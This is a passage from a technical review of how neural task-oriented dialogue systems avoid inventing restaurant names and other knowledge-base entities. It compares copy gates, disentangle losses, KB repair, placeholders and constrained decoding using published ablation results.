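These calculations apply to the formulas and do not rank the systems, which do different tasks. In real training, P_g and P_c change along with the gate, and a lower gate gives the attention more of the learning signal. Labels still seem worth the effort for restaurant records, because a reply about a restaurant consists mostly of words that are not in the KB, and a penalty on every token would discourage generating them. In Tan and colleagues' task, the source is a sentence, so copying its ordinary words does little harm.

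### Ordinary words that are also KB values

The label D depends only on whether a token occurs in the KB, and many KB values are everyday words. In the bAbI records that Raghu and colleagues print, one restaurant's values include "rome", "eight" and "cheap". Such words can state a fact about a record, as in "Blue Lantern is in the north", or just be part of a question.

Suppose the system asks, "Would you like the north, the south or the east?" The KB of three fictional restaurants has entries for the north and the south but none for the east. The disentangle loss then labels "north" and "south" for copying and "east" for generating, although all three words play the same role in the sentence. The same sentence would get different labels with another KB. If the model learns to keep its gate low throughout such lists, it may be unable to generate "east", which it can't copy from the KB either.

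Training on common values also does little to improve the attention. "North" occurs in two of the three records, and P_c adds up the weights at both, so the model can copy the word while attending to the wrong restaurant. A name or an address usually belongs to one record, so the model has to find that record to copy it correctly. One could restrict the labels to names, addresses and phone numbers, which would cover the most damaging invented values and leave words like "cheap" to the ordinary loss.

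The difficulty grows when the vocabulary consists of word pieces. *DKAF* shows that the GPT-2 tokenizer splits the bAbI name resto_rome_cheap_thai_2stars into pieces that include "rest", "o", "che", "ap" and "2". If every piece of every KB value counted as a KB token, the labels would cover a large part of an ordinary sentence. A better rule is to match complete values first and then label all their pieces.

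Matching complete values also has a weakness, because it misses values that are formatted differently in the text. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the table gives a footballer's date of birth as "3 april 1990", but the reference sentence has "april 3, 1990". Matching word by word finds the date, but also marks "indonesia" in "indonesia super league", because the table lists Indonesia as part of the player's place of birth.

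### Replies that name entities missing from the KB

The labels can be wrong in a more harmful way when the training dialogues are older than the KB. *DKAF* describes how this happens. Operators save copies of a KB only at intervals, and human agents often look up records in a separate application, so their conversation logs don't show what they saw. Developers then train on old conversations with the latest KB.

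*DKAF* distinguishes two effects of training on dialogues that disagree with the latest KB. In one example, the agent recommends La Margherita, which is missing from the latest KB, so the model can reproduce the reply only by memorising the name. In another, the agent tells the user that no Italian restaurant is available, although the latest KB contains one, Prezzo. Training on this reply teaches the model to ignore a record that matches the request.

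The disentangle loss is intended to prevent the model from generating names, but it makes the first problem worse by training the model to generate La_Margherita, which is out of date. That name is not in the KB, so D = 0 and the loss falls as the gate rises. The copy probability is 0, so the likelihood already contributes a gradient of −2 at g = 0.5. With γ = 1, the disentangle loss adds another −2.

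Solving this requires changing the training example itself, because taking the labels from a list of all entities in the dataset would still leave the model with nothing to copy. La_Margherita would then have D = 1, so the disentangle loss would push the gate down while the likelihood pushed it up. With γ = 1, the two would balance at g = 0.5.

The simplest option is to remove training text that the table does not support. Chen and colleagues filtered out sentences with rare words missing from the table, reasoning that the model could not have found their information there. Filtering takes little effort but loses data, which matters more for a dialogue collection of a few hundred conversations than for Wikipedia.

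*DKAF* keeps the dialogues and repairs the KB, estimating for each dialogue what the records looked like at the time. It does so in three steps:

- **Inserting rows.** A classifier reads the dialogue and predicts which entities belong together, for example that Bangkok City serves Thai food and is in the west. It learns from relations that the dialogue and the latest KB have in common.
- **Deleting rows.** A second model removes records that make the agent's reply hard to explain. In one dialogue the agent recommends Sala Thong although the KB contains Na Thai, which matches the request and has a higher rating. The model receives a reward if removing a row makes the entities in the agent's replies easier to predict.
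- **Completing rows.** A new row may lack a value that nobody mentioned, such as a rating. A third model chooses the value that best explains the order in which the agent recommended the restaurants.

After the first step, La Margherita is in the KB for that dialogue, so the model can copy the name and a disentangle label would be correct.

To test the repair, *DKAF* had to create the mismatch artificially. It used visitor numbers from the review site Yelp to simulate restaurants becoming unavailable, and made each hotel available with a probability of 0.75. It then changed the dialogues to match the records available at the time, but supplied only the final KB for training. The test dialogues agreed with their KB. The experiment used bAbI and the English part of BiTOD, which contains human-written conversations about hotels, restaurants and attractions. The table gives results for SimpleTOD,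 a dialogue model based on GPT-2.

| KB used in training | bAbI: dialogues in conflict (%) | bAbI: dialogues without a mistake (%) | BiTOD: dialogues in conflict (%) | BiTOD: KB entity F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest KB | 35.8 | 90.6 | 23 | 75.7 |
| Repaired by fixed rules | 0 | 53.1 | 5.08 | 77.3 |
| Repaired by *DKAF* | 2.8 | 99.2 | 6.94 | 83.3 |

The fixed rules removed more of the conflicts than *DKAF* did, yet they made the model much worse on bAbI. Both methods inserted 239 rows there, but the rules deleted 1,014 and *DKAF* deleted 207. A training dialogue with very few competing records may contain no conflict, but it gives the model little practice choosing the right record.

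Insertion seems to matter most. Without it, KB entity F1 on BiTOD was 74.9, slightly below the result with no repair. But part of that loss is indirect, because the deletion model gets no useful reward when a recommended restaurant is missing from the KB, and on BiTOD it stopped deleting rows.

The shares of 35.8% and 23% come from the simulation and don't estimate how common the problem is in practice. SimpleTOD has no gate, so the experiment measures the harm from mismatch in general, not from mismatch combined with a disentangle loss. The gradients suggest that the combination would be worse, but this is only a prediction from the formula.

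### Copying too much

A model that learns to copy readily may also copy at the wrong moment. Sample replies from BoSsNet and its early version contain some likely cases. When a user asks for the address and postcode of a restaurant called Prezzo, the reply gives the right address twice, as "22_atlantis_road at 22_atlantis_road". In a dialogue about Da Vinci Pizzeria, the restaurant's name replaces the "is" in "is there anything else". When a driver who has been offered two tea shops asks which is quicker to reach, the reply ends with the address of a third place, Town and Country.

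A gate that is too low for a single token can produce the second kind of error. Suppose the next word should be "is", which does not occur in the input, and the generator gives it a probability of 0.9. At g = 0.2, its probability in the mixture is 0.18. A restaurant's name with a copy probability of 0.5 gets 0.40, so the model outputs the name instead. The disentangle loss discourages this by pushing the gate up at tokens with D = 0, but only in the correct replies seen in training. When the model writes its own reply, one repeated name puts it in a situation that training did not cover, and the gate may be wrong again at the next token.

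These samples cannot show that the loss caused the errors, because Raghu and colleagues do not print replies to the same messages from a BoSsNet trained without the loss. Mem2Seq, which has no such loss, also repeats words in their examples, and repetition is common in small recurrent models.

The squared penalty of Tan and colleagues has no term that favours generating, so they limited copying by other means. They hid the source text's punctuation from the copy distribution to stop the model from copying whole sentences. When choosing among candidate replies, they added points for similarity in meaning to the source text and subtracted points for similarity in spelling. This encourages natural paraphrases of facts expressed in sentences, but the system needs to copy a restaurant's name or phone number exactly, because any change in spelling can turn a correct entity into an invented one.

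## What the losses changed in experiments

To measure what a training loss contributes, researchers train the same model with and without it, an experiment called an ablation. Raghu and colleagues did this for BoSsNet, whose disentangle loss pushes the gate towards copying at KB tokens. When they removed the loss, entity F1 on the CamRest restaurant dialogues fell from 43.1 to 40.1, while BLEU rose from 15.2 to 15.5. The loss therefore helped the model choose entities but made almost no difference to its wording.

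Two other parts of BoSsNet mattered more on this dataset. F1 fell to 36.9 when the encoder read the memory once instead of several times, and to 29 without the sequences in memory. A plain model without a copy mechanism scored 40.6, slightly more than BoSsNet without its loss. So for restaurants seen in training, BoSsNet scored higher than a model that generates every name only when it was trained with the loss, and by only 2.5 points.

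A drop of three F1 points may amount to very few names, since the CamRest test set has only 135 dialogues. If the reference replies contained 500 entities and the model's precision and recall were equal, a drop from 43.1 to 40.1 would mean about 15 fewer correct entities. Each score would also have a standard error of roughly 2 points from chance variation in the choice of test dialogues.

### Unseen values in the synthetic dialogues

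The loss made a much larger difference on the bAbI tests with unseen entities. In task 1, the system asks for a cuisine, a city, a party size and a price range, then writes a database call containing the user's answers. Task 5 covers a complete booking. The table gives the percentage of replies that matched the reference exactly. The BoSsNet figures come from the later version of the paper, and the other figures come from the early version.

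| Model | Task 1, unseen | Task 5, unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, no copying | 81.7 | 65.7 |
| BoSsNet without the disentangle loss | 83.2 | 66.7 |
| Ptr-Unk (copying) | 92.5 | 73.6 |
| Mem2Seq (copying) | 94.0 | 75.6 |
| BoSsNet | 100 | 91.7 |

The model without copying matched 81.7% of the replies in task 1 but completed no dialogue without a mistake. This would happen if it asked all the routine questions correctly but got every database call wrong because it could not write the unseen cuisine or city. BoSsNet without the loss scored only 1.5 points higher. If it also got the routine questions right, fewer than one in ten of its database calls were correct.

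Without the disentangle loss, BoSsNet apparently gained almost nothing from being able to copy. But there are other ways to teach copying, since Mem2Seq and Ptr-Unk, which follows the design of Gulcehre and colleagues, both did better than BoSsNet did without the loss.

Task 1 also tests a narrower skill than recommending a restaurant, because the words in the database call come from the user's messages and the model does not have to find a record. The drop from 100 to 83.2 is good evidence that the loss helps a model copy unseen words from the conversation, but it is little evidence of how the loss affects names that exist only in the KB.

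### Why an early version gained so little from the loss

The early version of the BoSsNet paper contains an ablation with a quite different result. Raghu and colleagues started with a basic copying model and added one component at a time. These are the percentages of matched replies on the tests with unseen entities:

| Components | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
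| Basic copying model | 75.7 | 78.8 | 83.2 | 57.0 | 63.7 |
| + two-level attention | 75.6 | 78.8 | 85.3 | 57.0 | 65.2 |
| + loss on the gate | 75.6 | 78.8 | 86.9 | 57.0 | 66.1 |
| + extra weight on copying (ρ) | 75.6 | 78.9 | 93.2 | 100 | 73.2 |
| + hidden KB words in training | 100 | 100 | 95.6 | 100 | 89.3 |

The loss on the gate added 1.6 points in task 3, where the system recommends restaurants, and 0.9 in task 5. It added nothing in task 4, where the user asks for a restaurant's address or phone number. The score there stayed at 57.0, the same as for the model without copying. The task 4 score reached 100 only when Raghu and colleagues multiplied the copy distribution by ρ.

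The formulas suggest that this is because the attention, which has to learn where the address is, receives a stronger training signal from ρ than it can get from the loss on the gate. In the early version, the training loss applies a softmax to the score g · P_g + ρ · (1 − g) · P_c, so a small increase in the copy probability P_c raises the score by ρ · (1 − g) times as much. At g = 0.5 and ρ = 1, this factor is 0.5. Lowering the gate g to 0 can only double the factor to 1, whereas setting ρ to 4 raises it to 2 without changing the gate.

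The later version uses −log p without the extra softmax. When the gate is close to 0, p nearly equals P_c, so almost all of the learning signal reaches the attention. This could explain why the later model needs no ρ and depends so heavily on the disentangle loss. No experiment changes only the softmax, so this explanation is an inference from the two formulas.

Raghu and colleagues added the hiding of KB words during training last, so the last two rows also show the effect of removing it from the complete early model. Without it, accuracy drops from 100 to 75.6 in task 1, from 100 to 78.9 in task 2 and from 89.3 to 73.2 in task 5. Accuracy barely changes in tasks 3 and 4 because the model copies from the KB in those tasks, not from the user's messages.

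The most important component thus depends on the test. On CamRest, it is clearly the memory. For unseen words in a user's message, the model seems to need both hidden KB words in training and a signal that favours copying, as it failed at most database calls when either was missing. For unseen names in the KB, ρ accounted for most of the improvement in the early ablation.

In task 5 with unseen entities, even the complete early model finished only 9.7% of the dialogues without an error, although it matched 89.3% of the replies.

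### Copying without the loss in human conversations

The extra losses matter more because a copy mechanism does not reliably help by itself. Raghu and colleagues attribute its poor result on CamRest to long inputs and little training data, but the mechanism also did poorly on the in-car dataset SMD, where entity F1 was 16.9 with copying and 34.9 without.

Other experiments only partly agree. The table compares these results to those in the early version of the paper and to the scores Wen and colleagues published with their model DSR.

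| Experiment | Entity F1 without copying | Entity F1 with copying |
|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues, CamRest, early version | 12.5 | 17.9 |
| Raghu and colleagues, CamRest, later version | 40.6 | 32.2 |
| Raghu and colleagues, SMD, early version | 19.9 | 22.7 |
| Raghu and colleagues, SMD, later version | 34.9 | 16.9 |
| Wen and colleagues, SMD navigation | 17.5 | 23.7 |
| Wen and colleagues, SMD weather | 53.5 | 53.1 |

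Copying helped on both datasets in the early version but hurt on both in the later one. The biggest change was in the models without copying, whose CamRest score rose by 28 points. A baseline that changes this much must depend heavily on how researchers train or score it, so the finding that copying is worse than not copying seems fragile.

Eric and colleagues' own SMD experiments give some support to the pessimistic result. Of the trained baselines, the copying model had the lowest entity F1 overall, although it was the best on weather. They concluded that it did not generalise well across several domains. In Wen and colleagues' results, copying gained 6.2 points in navigation and made no real difference in weather.

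These results suggest that plain copying brings a small gain at best when a model has to search the KB without a structured memory. The best copying score in the table for navigation is 23.7, less than half of the 56.9 that DSR reached with row and column probabilities. The results do not settle whether plain copying helps or hurts in human conversations.

### Replacing the names in the KB

A model can do well on CamRest by remembering Cambridge restaurants, because the same ones occur in training and testing. Raghu and colleagues therefore designed knowledge adaptability tests, which give a trained model test dialogues with a growing share of the KB entities, from 0 to 100%, replaced by new ones. These include cuisines and addresses as well as restaurant names. The task stays the same, so if performance falls, the model was relying on familiar values.

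*Generalisation of End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog Systems to Unseen Knowledge* (Raghu, 2024) reports that on CamRest, the plain sequence-to-sequence model and Mem2Seq perform worse as the share of unseen entities grows, while BoSsNet maintains its performance. Mem2Seq can copy, so having a copy mechanism was evidently not enough to make a model independent of the names it saw in training.

A flat curve means that BoSsNet handles new names about as well as familiar ones, but with an entity F1 of about 43, its responses could still have many wrong, missing or invented entities at every point on the curve. The curves compare BoSsNet with models that differ from it in memory and training as well as in the loss. A curve for BoSsNet without the disentangle loss would show how much of the stability comes from the loss.

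This comparison would be especially useful because the loss added just three points on CamRest with familiar names. If the loss mainly keeps the model from using memorised names, its benefit should grow as the names change. The large effects in bAbI tasks 1 and 5 suggest this, but those dialogues are synthetic.

Raghu and colleagues also collected human ratings, both with the original entities and with 50% of them unseen. Crowdworkers read the conversation, the relevant KB record and an example of a valid reply, then ticked all the model replies that contained the relevant information. In a separate test, they rated each reply's grammar from 0 to 3. Each test had 200 annotations per dataset.

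A tick applies to the whole reply. If the user asks for Blue Lantern's address, a rater should reject a reply that gives Copper Pot's address, the address of the closed Siam Garden, or no address. Higher ratings can therefore show that a model is more useful, but not that it invents fewer names.

### Memorised names in MultiWOZ

Qian, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ*, applied a similar test to dialogue state tracking. They noticed that some values dominate the MultiWOZ data. Cambridge is the destination in about half of the train dialogues, although there are 13 possible destinations. The test set has the same imbalance, so a model that assumes Cambridge will often be right.

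In one of their examples, the user mentions a train and a Wednesday but no destination. SimpleTOD correctly records the day and then adds "train destination cambridge". In a reply, this would be called an invented entity. A search based on it would return trains to a place the user didn't ask for.

Qian and colleagues built a new test set by replacing the entities with values of a similar type from the Schema-Guided dialogue dataset. They tested DST-BART, a language model that generates the state as text. Its joint goal accuracy, the share of turns in which every recorded value is right, fell from 56.0% to 27.0%, a drop far larger than the reported uncertainties of 0.7 and 2.0 points. In one dialogue with replaced names, the user books Hotel Kings Cross, but the model records "a and b guest house", which nobody has mentioned.

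Joint goal accuracy does not show how many of the new errors were of this kind, because one misspelled name or one missing value makes the whole turn wrong. Qian and colleagues also reported results on the new test only for DST-BART, which has no copy mechanism, although their other experiments included TRADE, which can copy from the dialogue.

*Know Thy Strengths* compares two models that copy spans of text with three that generate the dialogue state. To test for unsupported names, it scrambles the letters of each name, so that "cambridge" becomes "mbadgceir", and measures how often a predicted name occurs in the dialogue. The figures are percentages, each the median of five training runs.

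| Model | Method | Predicted names found in the dialogue, original | Predicted names found in the dialogue, scrambled | Turns right in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripPy | Copies | 100 | 100 | 16.5 |
| ConvBERT-DG | Copies | 100 | 100 | 16.2 |
| BART-DST | Generates | 94.8 | 75.4 | 9.8 |
| SOLOIST | Generates | 94.9 | 81.1 | 10.7 |
| MUPPET-DST | Generates | 94.6 | 68.4 | 7.8 |

About 5% of the names that the generating models predicted were absent from the dialogue when the names were familiar, and between 19% and 32% were absent when the names were scrambled. The copying models never predicted an absent name, as expected of models that select names from the text.

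The copying models did not invent names, but the last column shows that they got the complete state right in both versions of a turn only about 16% of the time, compared with 8% to 11% for the generating models. They must often have selected the wrong text or missed a value.

The test is an imperfect measure of memorisation for two reasons. A generating model that misspells "mbadgceir" gets the same penalty as one that writes "cambridge", and random letter strings are probably harder to spell than the name of a new restaurant. The increase may therefore overstate how often a model would return to an old name after a normal change in the KB. The two groups of models also differ in ways other than copying, so the comparison is not an ablation. For example, the copying models are weaker when the user rephrases a request.

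### A gate penalty without a test of its own

Tan and colleagues used their squared gate penalty in a system that competed in DSTC9, a 2020 dialogue challenge. Their ablation removes components one at a time without restoring them, and copying is the third removed. The scores compare the system's replies with reference replies, and METEOR also credits related word forms and synonyms.

| System | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
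|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, without re-ranking of replies | 0.1512 | 0.4534 | 0.4317 |
| Without the modified search | 0.1490 | 0.4536 | 0.4342 |
| Also without separate answer and closing phrase | 0.1473 | 0.4485 | 0.4311 |
| Also without copying | 0.1424 | 0.4322 | 0.4194 |

Removing copying lowered METEOR from 0.4485 to 0.4322, the largest METEOR drop in this table. But removing copying also removed the penalty, because a system without copying has no gate. Tan and colleagues did not train a system that copies without the penalty, so the penalty might account for the whole gain, or it might have made the gain smaller.

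The scores are also a poor measure of factual accuracy. In the example about booking confirmations, the system without copying writes that the user will get an email instead of a text message. In another, all versions give the right opening times for a station, but the one without copying writes "5 am" instead of "05:00". Both differences can lower word overlap with the reference, but only the email is an error.

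Tan and colleagues ran the ablation on the validation set, which uses the same 2,900 short texts as the training data. The official test set draws on about 12,000 texts, many of them about places the system had not seen. Copying should help most with unfamiliar texts, so the validation scores may understate its value.

### Single runs and uncounted names

The main evidence for the disentangle loss consists of single scores. Raghu and colleagues do not report how much these scores vary between training runs, and the variation can be large for this kind of behaviour. In *Know Thy Strengths*, the share of supported names for MUPPET-DST under scrambling has a standard error of 3.8 points over five runs, which corresponds to a typical spread of about 8 points between runs. The 25-point drop on bAbI task 5 is probably too large to be explained by such variation, but the three-point drop on CamRest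 might not be.

Scores for the same model also differ greatly between papers. Mem2Seq has an entity F1 of 39.5 on CamRest in the early BoSsNet paper and 52.4 in *Multi-level Memory for Task Oriented Dialogs*, although both papers used the code that Mem2Seq's developers released. This gap is more than four times the effect of the disentangle loss, so only comparisons within one experiment are informative.

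Raghu and colleagues searched values from 0 to 1.5 for γ, the weight of the loss. A value of 0 would have removed the loss, but they selected a nonzero value, which gives slight additional support for using it. However, they also chose the learning rate and model size for the version with the loss. If they kept those settings when they removed it, the model without the loss may have been at a disadvantage.

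Repeating the experiment would be easy and quick. The published code, *BossNet*, has a command-line option for the weight of the loss, and a training run on CamRest took 681 seconds with a fairly small model. At that size, ten runs with the loss and ten without would have taken less than four hours, and somewhat longer with the larger settings that Raghu and colleagues finally used.

The same runs could also provide the missing count of invented names. Each name in CamRest is a single token, and every original name is out of date in the knowledge adaptability test with all entities replaced. A script would only need to count how often an original restaurant, address or phone number appears in the replies. Comparing this count with and without the loss would directly test whether the loss stops a model from repeating names it memorised.

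## Placeholders, copy layers and restricted choices in pretrained models

A loss on the gate makes a memorised name less likely, but the generator can still produce it. Delexicalisation is stricter because it replaces the entities in the training replies with placeholders, leaving the generator no names to learn.

### Placeholders

Delexicalisation changes both the training data and the way the system writes a reply:

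1. Before training, a program searches the replies for KB values and replaces each one with the name of its field. "Siam Garden is at 3 Park Row" becomes "[restaurant_name] is at [restaurant_address]".
2. The generator learns to write such templates.
3. When a user asks for a restaurant, the system searches the current KB and selects a record.
4. The generator writes a template, and a program replaces each placeholder with the value of that field in the selected record.

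If Siam Garden has closed and Blue Lantern has opened, the search returns Blue Lantern and the old template still works. *Constrained Decoding for Neural NLG from Compositional Representations in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2019) gives another reason for using placeholders. Names, dates and places usually go into a reply unchanged and don't affect the rest of the sentence, so replacing them with placeholders shrinks the vocabulary, and the model doesn't have to learn rare words. The paper mentions copying as an alternative but does not test it.

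The protection depends on how accurately the search in step 1 finds database values. According to *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (2021), the string matching for MultiWOZ is imprecise and leaves some values in the text. If a training reply contains "3 Park Rd" and the KB has "3 Park Row", the address may stay in the reply, and the generator can memorise it. Research groups also do the matching differently. Of the replies in the MultiWOZ test set that contain a placeholder in at least one group's version, only 17.52% are identical in all versions. A pretrained language model can also still generate a name itself, because its word pieces can spell any name, although training on templates makes this unlikely.

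Placeholders also allow other errors. If the state tracker records the wrong area, the program will fill the template from the wrong record. It can also take the value from the wrong domain, because in MultiWOZ both hotels and restaurants have names and addresses. *A Hybrid Task-Oriented Dialog System with Domain and Task Adaptive Pretraining* (2021) uses shared placeholders for such fields so that the generator has fewer to learn. It then predicts the domain of each turn to decide how to fill them, and a wrong prediction would put a hotel's name into a sentence about dinner. If a template offers two restaurants, the program needs two records and has to match each placeholder to the right one.

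Finally, filling in a placeholder can produce awkward text. Madotto and colleagues give the example of "an expensive restaurant", which becomes "an [price-range] restaurant" and is ungrammatical if the value is "cheap". *Sequence-to-Sequence Data Augmentation for Dialogue Language Understanding* (2018), which uses templates to make artificial user requests, has a template about eating at some type of place, for which "hospital" is a valid but absurd value. Its remedy is to prefer values that occurred among similar words in the training data. That would help little with a newly opened restaurant, whose name would not be in the data.

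### Sketch tags

*Global-to-local Memory Pointer Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Wu, Socher and Xiong, 2019) kept the placeholders but had the network fill them. The decoder first writes a sketch such as "@poi is @distance away", where "poi" stands for point of interest. Whenever it produces a placeholder, a pointer selects a value from a memory of KB triples and dialogue words, similar to Mem2Seq's, so the system needs no explicit search.

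The pointer works in two stages. Before the decoder starts, the network gives each memory cell i a filter value:

G_i = σ(q · c_i)

Here q represents the dialogue and c_i is the cell's vector. The G_i values need not sum to 1, so several cells can pass the filter. Training pushes G_i towards 1 if the cell's value occurs in the reference reply and towards 0 otherwise. At each tag, the decoder multiplies every c_i by G_i and then computes its attention over the cells.

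Suppose the decoder has written "@name is at @address", and the addresses of Blue Lantern and Copper Pot both have an attention score of 3. Without the filter, they would be equally likely. Multiplying the scores by filter values of 0.9 and 0.2 changes them to 2.7 and 0.6, which gives Blue Lantern's address 0.89 of their combined weight.

A tag acts as an all-or-nothing gate. The decoder uses the vocabulary for ordinary words and the pointer at tags, so a high generation probability for Siam_Garden can't outweigh the pointer. The pointer also has its own training loss, −log of the weight it gives to the correct position. A confident generator therefore can't weaken the attention's learning signal, whereas it can when the model mixes generating and copying.

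The published rule does not require the pointer to choose an address for an @address tag, or to choose the name and address from the same record. It does prevent the decoder from using a memory cell twice, which might have prevented BoSsNet's reply "22_atlantis_road at 22_atlantis_road". But if the sketch contains one tag too many, the pointer has to fill the extra tag with something else, such as another restaurant's address.

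On bAbI task 5 with unseen entities, the network matched 92.0% of the replies, almost the same as the 91.7% of BoSsNet with its disentangle loss. It completed 21.7% of the dialogues without a mistake. On task 1 it matched every reply, but Wu and colleagues also hid random input tokens during training. A similar step raised the early BoSsNet from 75.6% to 100% on that task, so the perfect score may not be due to the tags.

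The difference is larger in human conversations. On the in-car dataset SMD, the network reached an entity F1 of 59.97, while Madotto and colleagues list 35.9 for BoSsNet. The models differ in much more than the tags, and the scores come from different papers, but differences in scoring alone are unlikely to explain the 24-point gap. Some of the network's replies are still clumsy, such as "There is a gas station locally Valero is 4 miles away" to a driver who needs petrol.

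### A copy layer on GPT-2

Pretrained language models made placeholders less attractive. GPT-2 was pretrained on ordinary text, which doesn't contain "[restaurant_address]", so training it on templates makes poor use of that pretraining. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Oriented Dialogue System as Natural Language Generation*, therefore restored the real names and tested whether a copy layer could keep them correct.

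Their model, GPT-Adapter-CopyNet, generates the dialogue state, the system's action and the reply as one sequence. The program inserts up to three search results between the state and the action. Training adjusts only the copy layer and the adapters, which are small layers added inside the network, and leaves GPT-2's 117 million parameters unchanged. The copy layer uses the attention weights of GPT-2's last layer as copy probabilities and mixes them with GPT-2's predictions through a gate, as in the pointer-generator. Training the gate uses the ordinary likelihood and no auxiliary loss.

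Wang and colleagues tested five versions on 500 tasks with a simulated user. Precision and recall measure how well the information the system supplies, such as a phone number, matches what the user requested. The booking rate is the share of bookings that meet all the user's requirements.

| Version | Precision | Recall | Booking rate (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | 0.87 | 0.89 | 86.3 | 78.6 |
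| Natural text | 0.78 | 0.92 | 81.3 | 78.0 |
| Natural text, adapters and copy layer (full model) | 0.79 | 0.95 | 91.0 | 82.8 |
| Natural text and adapters | 0.76 | 0.94 | 85.5 | 80.2 |
| Placeholders, adapters and copy layer | 0.85 | 0.90 | 89.3 | 80.0 |

Replacing placeholders with natural text lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.78, so the share of incorrect information rose from roughly 13% to 22%. The copy layer recovered little of this loss. Precision was 0.79 with it and 0.76 without it. Both versions with placeholders were clearly more precise than any version that wrote the values itself.

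The copy layer helped more with bookings. Removing it lowered the booking rate from 91.0% to 85.5%, and the full model also did better than the system with placeholders. This is plausible because a booking depends on details the user states in the conversation, such as the day and the number of people. The model has to put these into the dialogue state, where placeholders don't help. Copying a word from the user's message is also easier than choosing one of several postcodes in the search results.

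The full model's task completion rate was 2.6 percentage points higher than that of the version without a copy layer. With 500 tasks, the standard error of such a difference is about 2.5 points, so this result could be due to chance. Precision also does not show whether an incorrect postcode belonged to another hotel or to none.

Wang and colleagues also report results on MultiWOZ, where natural text lowered Inform from 84.4 to 79.6 and the full model raised it to 85.8. But to use the standard scorer, they turned the names in the replies back into placeholders, so the scores do not depend on which name the model wrote. They did not test a version with a loss on the gate, so the experiment does not show whether a disentangle loss would have closed the gap in precision.

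### Training the KB into the weights

Madotto and colleagues took the opposite approach. Their method, which Huang and colleagues call GPT-KE, trains GPT-2 to store the current KB in its weights and generate entities from there. At test time, the model's only input is the conversation.

The method uses delexicalisation to produce training data. A program turns a training dialogue into a template and pairs the template with a database query that describes the user's goal, such as finding the nearest place of a given type. It then runs the query on the KB and fills the template once for each result. If Blue Lantern has replaced Siam Garden in the KB, the new dialogues recommend Blue Lantern. Madotto and colleagues made 32,361 dialogues from 161 CamRest templates.

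On bAbI task 5, the model matched 99.01% of the replies in the test with unseen entities and completed 94.90% of the dialogues without a mistake. The same model trained without the generated dialogues matched 70.14% and completed none. With them, it did far better than any copying model, but the generated dialogues contain the entities that are missing from the original training dialogues. The test therefore shows that GPT-2 can memorise a small KB almost perfectly, but does not measure how it handles names it has never seen.

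GPT-KE, which relies on memory, also worked well on CamRest, where human raters judged 83.50% of its entities correct, compared with 70.37% for GPT-2 with the search results in its input and 77.33% for the KB retriever of Qin and colleagues. On single-domain MultiWOZ dialogues, GPT-KE reached 73.38% and the placeholder system DAMD 67.97%. GPT-KE used no dialogue-state labels and much shorter inputs. A complete CamRest dialogue took up at most 156 tokens, or 393 with the relevant KB records.

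The main drawback is that every change to the KB requires more training. In SMD each dialogue has its own KB, so Madotto and colleagues had to fine-tune the model separately for each test dialogue. They used an average of 469 generated dialogues for navigation, 162 for the calendar and 6,629 for weather. Deleting a restaurant may be harder than adding one, because leaving it out of the new dialogues lowers the probability of its name only indirectly.

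KB size is also a limit. For OpenDialKG, a dataset about films, books, music and sport, the KB has 100,000 entities, and the templates could have produced over a billion dialogues. With the KB reduced to 5,691 entities, precision on entities absent from the original training data rose only from 0.66% to 2.11%. A model that received the correct KB path in its input reached 5.55%, so the test was hard for any method. Noisy templates contributed to the low scores.

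### Writing out the record before the reply

Huang and colleagues kept the generated training dialogues but split the task into two steps. Their system, ECO, first generates a complete KB record, such as "[name] arbury lodge guesthouse [address] 82 arbury road". A second decoder then generates the reply from the conversation and this record.

While ECO writes the record, a prefix tree restricts its choices. The tree contains every record in the KB as a path of tokens, and at each step the decoder may choose only a token that continues one of these paths. If P(w) is the decoder's original probability for token w, the new probability is

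P'(w) = P(w) / Z for allowed tokens, and 0 for all others

where Z is the sum of P(w) over the allowed tokens. In the Arbury Lodge example, the decoder without the tree preferred "52 gilbert road", an address that does not belong to the guesthouse. With the tree, it wrote the correct one.

In the KB with three restaurants, only "Lantern" can follow "Blue", so the decoder cannot write "Blue House" or "Blue Garden". Once the name is complete, the tree also determines the address. But the tree does not help the decoder choose among the first tokens it allows. Suppose the decoder gives 0.60 to "Siam", 0.20 to "Copper", 0.15 to "Blue" and 0.05 to "Casa". "Siam" is not in the tree, so the other three probabilities are rescaled to 0.50, 0.375 and 0.125. The decoder then writes the complete and correct record of Copper Pot, which is the wrong restaurant, instead of an invented name beginning with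 "Siam".

The table compares the systems on single-domain MultiWOZ dialogues. BART-KE is GPT-KE's method applied to BART, the language model that ECO uses.

| System | Source of the names | Inform | Success | Entity F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMD | Placeholders filled after a search | 72.12 | 61.06 | not reported |
| GPT-2 | Original training dialogues | 64.60 | 51.77 | 30.38 |
| GPT-KE | KB trained into the weights | 72.57 | 64.16 | 39.58 |
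| BART-KE | KB trained into the weights | 70.94 | 61.36 | 39.31 |
| ECO | Record first, then the reply | 83.63 | 75.37 | 40.87 |

ECO's Inform score is almost 13 points higher than that of BART-KE, its fairest comparison, but its F1 is only 1.6 points higher. Huang and colleagues attribute this difference to cases where more than one record satisfies the user's goal. A suitable restaurant that differs from the reference counts for Inform but not for F1. These cases made up 54% of the test set, and ECO's F1 was 31.03 on them, compared with 61.09 where only one record was suitable. On CamRest, F1 was 54.85 for GPT-KE, 70.42 for BART-KE and 71.56 for ECO, so most of ECO's gain over GPT-KE came with the change of language model.

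Without the tree, ECO's Inform score fell to 80.68 and the share of turns whose entities all fit one record fell from 56.84% to 56.31%, which is within the variation between runs. ECO was still more consistent than BART-KE, which scored 52.96%, so most of the improvement in consistency seems to come from writing the record first. The tree does not restrict the second decoder, so the reply can still depart from the record.

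In principle, the tree also gives ECO an advantage over GPT-KE when the KB changes. Without retraining the model, an operator could delete Siam Garden's path so that the first decoder could no longer generate that record. Adding Blue Lantern's path would make the new record possible, though the decoder might rarely generate it. Huang and colleagues did not test an edited KB.

### Copying without a copy layer

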